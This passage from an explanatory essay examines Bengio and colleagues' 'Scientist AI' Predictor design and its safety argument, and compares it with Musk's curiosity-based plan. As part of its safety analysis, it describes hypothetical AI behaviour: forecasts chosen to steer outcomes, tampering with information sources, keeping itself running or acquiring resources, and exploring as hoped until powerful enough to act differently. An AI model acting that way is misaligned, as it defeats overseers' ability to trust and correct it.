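The second step distinguishes the Predictor from an ordinary language model. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new headache pill works. Customers write glowing reviews 90% of the time if it works and 60% of the time if it doesn't, because the maker pays for some of them. After three independent glowing reviews, the chance that the pill works is 0.2 × 0.9³ / (0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.6³), or about 46%. The chance that the next review will also be glowing is 74%. A language model learns to predict the review, while the Predictor is supposed to answer the question about the pill.

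The third step is meant to stop the Predictor from acquiring goals. If training rewarded it for being right about the future, it might learn to make the future easier to predict. For example, a widely believed forecast that a bank will fail can make savers withdraw their money and so cause the failure. A forecast that the bank is safe might also come true. A system that preferred one outcome could bring it about by forecasting it, and still be accurate. Under Bengio and colleagues' rules, training does not reward the Predictor for either outcome. When several forecasts would each come true if released, the separate software chooses between them by written rules that people can inspect, which could, for instance, favor the forecast with the lowest risk of harm.

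Training the Predictor would still involve a kind of exploration, because it has to find good theories among a vast number of possible ones. The 2025 paper compares this to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, which shows the height of places already visited but not where to go next. The system would search among theories inside a computer, so it could be very inventive in looking for explanations without acting on the outside world.

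Nobody has yet built the full system. The 2026 paper sets out what the data-rewriting software must achieve but gives no finished method. The 2025 paper acknowledges that the learning methods it proposes to use had worked only on fairly short theories in particular subjects. Its planned first step was to adapt existing language models to check other AI systems' actions for danger.

### How strong the safety argument is

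LawZero announced the 2026 paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Its central result concerns the possibility that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

We can sort all the Predictors that random starting weights could produce into groups with similar training scores. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

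The formula follows easily from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would usually require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 bad replies to each. If each of these 10,000 mistakes independently had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of all of them happening would be 10^−20,000.

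They give this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that the mistakes are independent. Real mistakes often share a cause. For example, a Predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could approve all 10,000 replies. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a convenient error would be rare and that nothing in training would favour it, but they acknowledge that neither R nor C can be calculated directly in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

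### Choosing experiments

A Predictor that only answered questions could hold a lot of knowledge without any motive to learn, as a language model does after the first stage of training. But a scientist also has to decide what to find out next, so Bengio and colleagues propose a second network that suggests experiments. The more an experiment is likely to reveal about which theory is true, the more often the network suggests it.

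Suppose a bridge is cracking, and salt and vibration are equally likely causes. Engineers could soak a sample of the steel in salt water, which would crack it 90% of the time under the salt theory and 10% of the time under the vibration theory. This test would reduce their uncertainty about the cause from 1 bit to an expected 0.47 bits, so its expected information gain is 0.53 bits. The result of a coin toss is equally uncertain, but its expected information gain is zero because it doesn't depend on why the bridge is cracking. The network should therefore suggest the salt water test rather than the coin toss.

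The knowledge-seeking agent of Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter tries to maximise this quantity, so the network again seems to have a motive to learn. It prefers one action to another because of what that action would reveal, and a preference between outcomes counts as a goal under the 2025 paper's definition.

Bengio and colleagues answer that what matters is which part of the system has the motive. In the 2025 plan, the network only suggests experiments, people carry them out, and the AI checks each one for danger. The 2026 paper applies the same division to web searches and other tools. Software outside the Predictor decides what to look up, using rules that people can inspect, and the Predictor receives the result as part of its next question. If the component that chooses searches is itself a trained network, its training should reward only better predictions.

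*AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for ordinary work. The outside software receives a goal, such as fixing a bug in a program, and proposes a change. The Predictor estimates what the change would do.

This answer moves and narrows the motive to seek information but doesn't remove it. A network that scores one experiment at a time has no reason to keep itself running or to acquire a bigger laboratory. It would have a reason to do both if developers scored it on everything the system would learn over a century. The 2025 paper warns that, even with single experiments, the AI might tamper with the sources of its information, and suggests excluding such tampering from the experiments the AI may consider.

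The separation also depends on people still making the decisions. If engineers automatically ran every suggested experiment and fed back the results, the whole system would behave much like a knowledge-seeking agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to reach a goal and carrying out the answers. They also accept that training the Predictor on live interaction, with feedback from the results, would bring back the pressure to acquire goals that they had designed the training to remove.

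### What each proposal assumes about drives

Musk's plan works only if training gives an AI a lasting curiosity that is aimed at the right things and best satisfied by letting people live well. Each of these conditions could fail separately. An AI might learn a habit that stops working in new surroundings, value random noise, or value people only as things to study.

Bengio's plan requires that a system can understand the world without a drive of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument supports part of this, because it holds that a system can do what curiosity does without any love of discovery. But their cube maker still has a goal that makes information worth having. In Scientist AI, that goal would have to come from the people asking the questions or from the software around the Predictor. The plan also requires that drives not appear by accident. If they arise mainly because training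 rewards their results, training on a fixed set of data should prevent most of them. But drives may also come from imitating people, in which case the plan depends heavily on how well its first step separates what people say from what is true.

Developers could test part of Bengio's plan. The 2026 paper suggests repeating the training from independent random starting weights, then searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar scores. If they found many, the claim that R is small would be false, though finding none wouldn't prove it true. Musk's plan is harder to test this way, because an AI with the wrong kind of curiosity might explore as its developers hoped until it was powerful enough to act differently.
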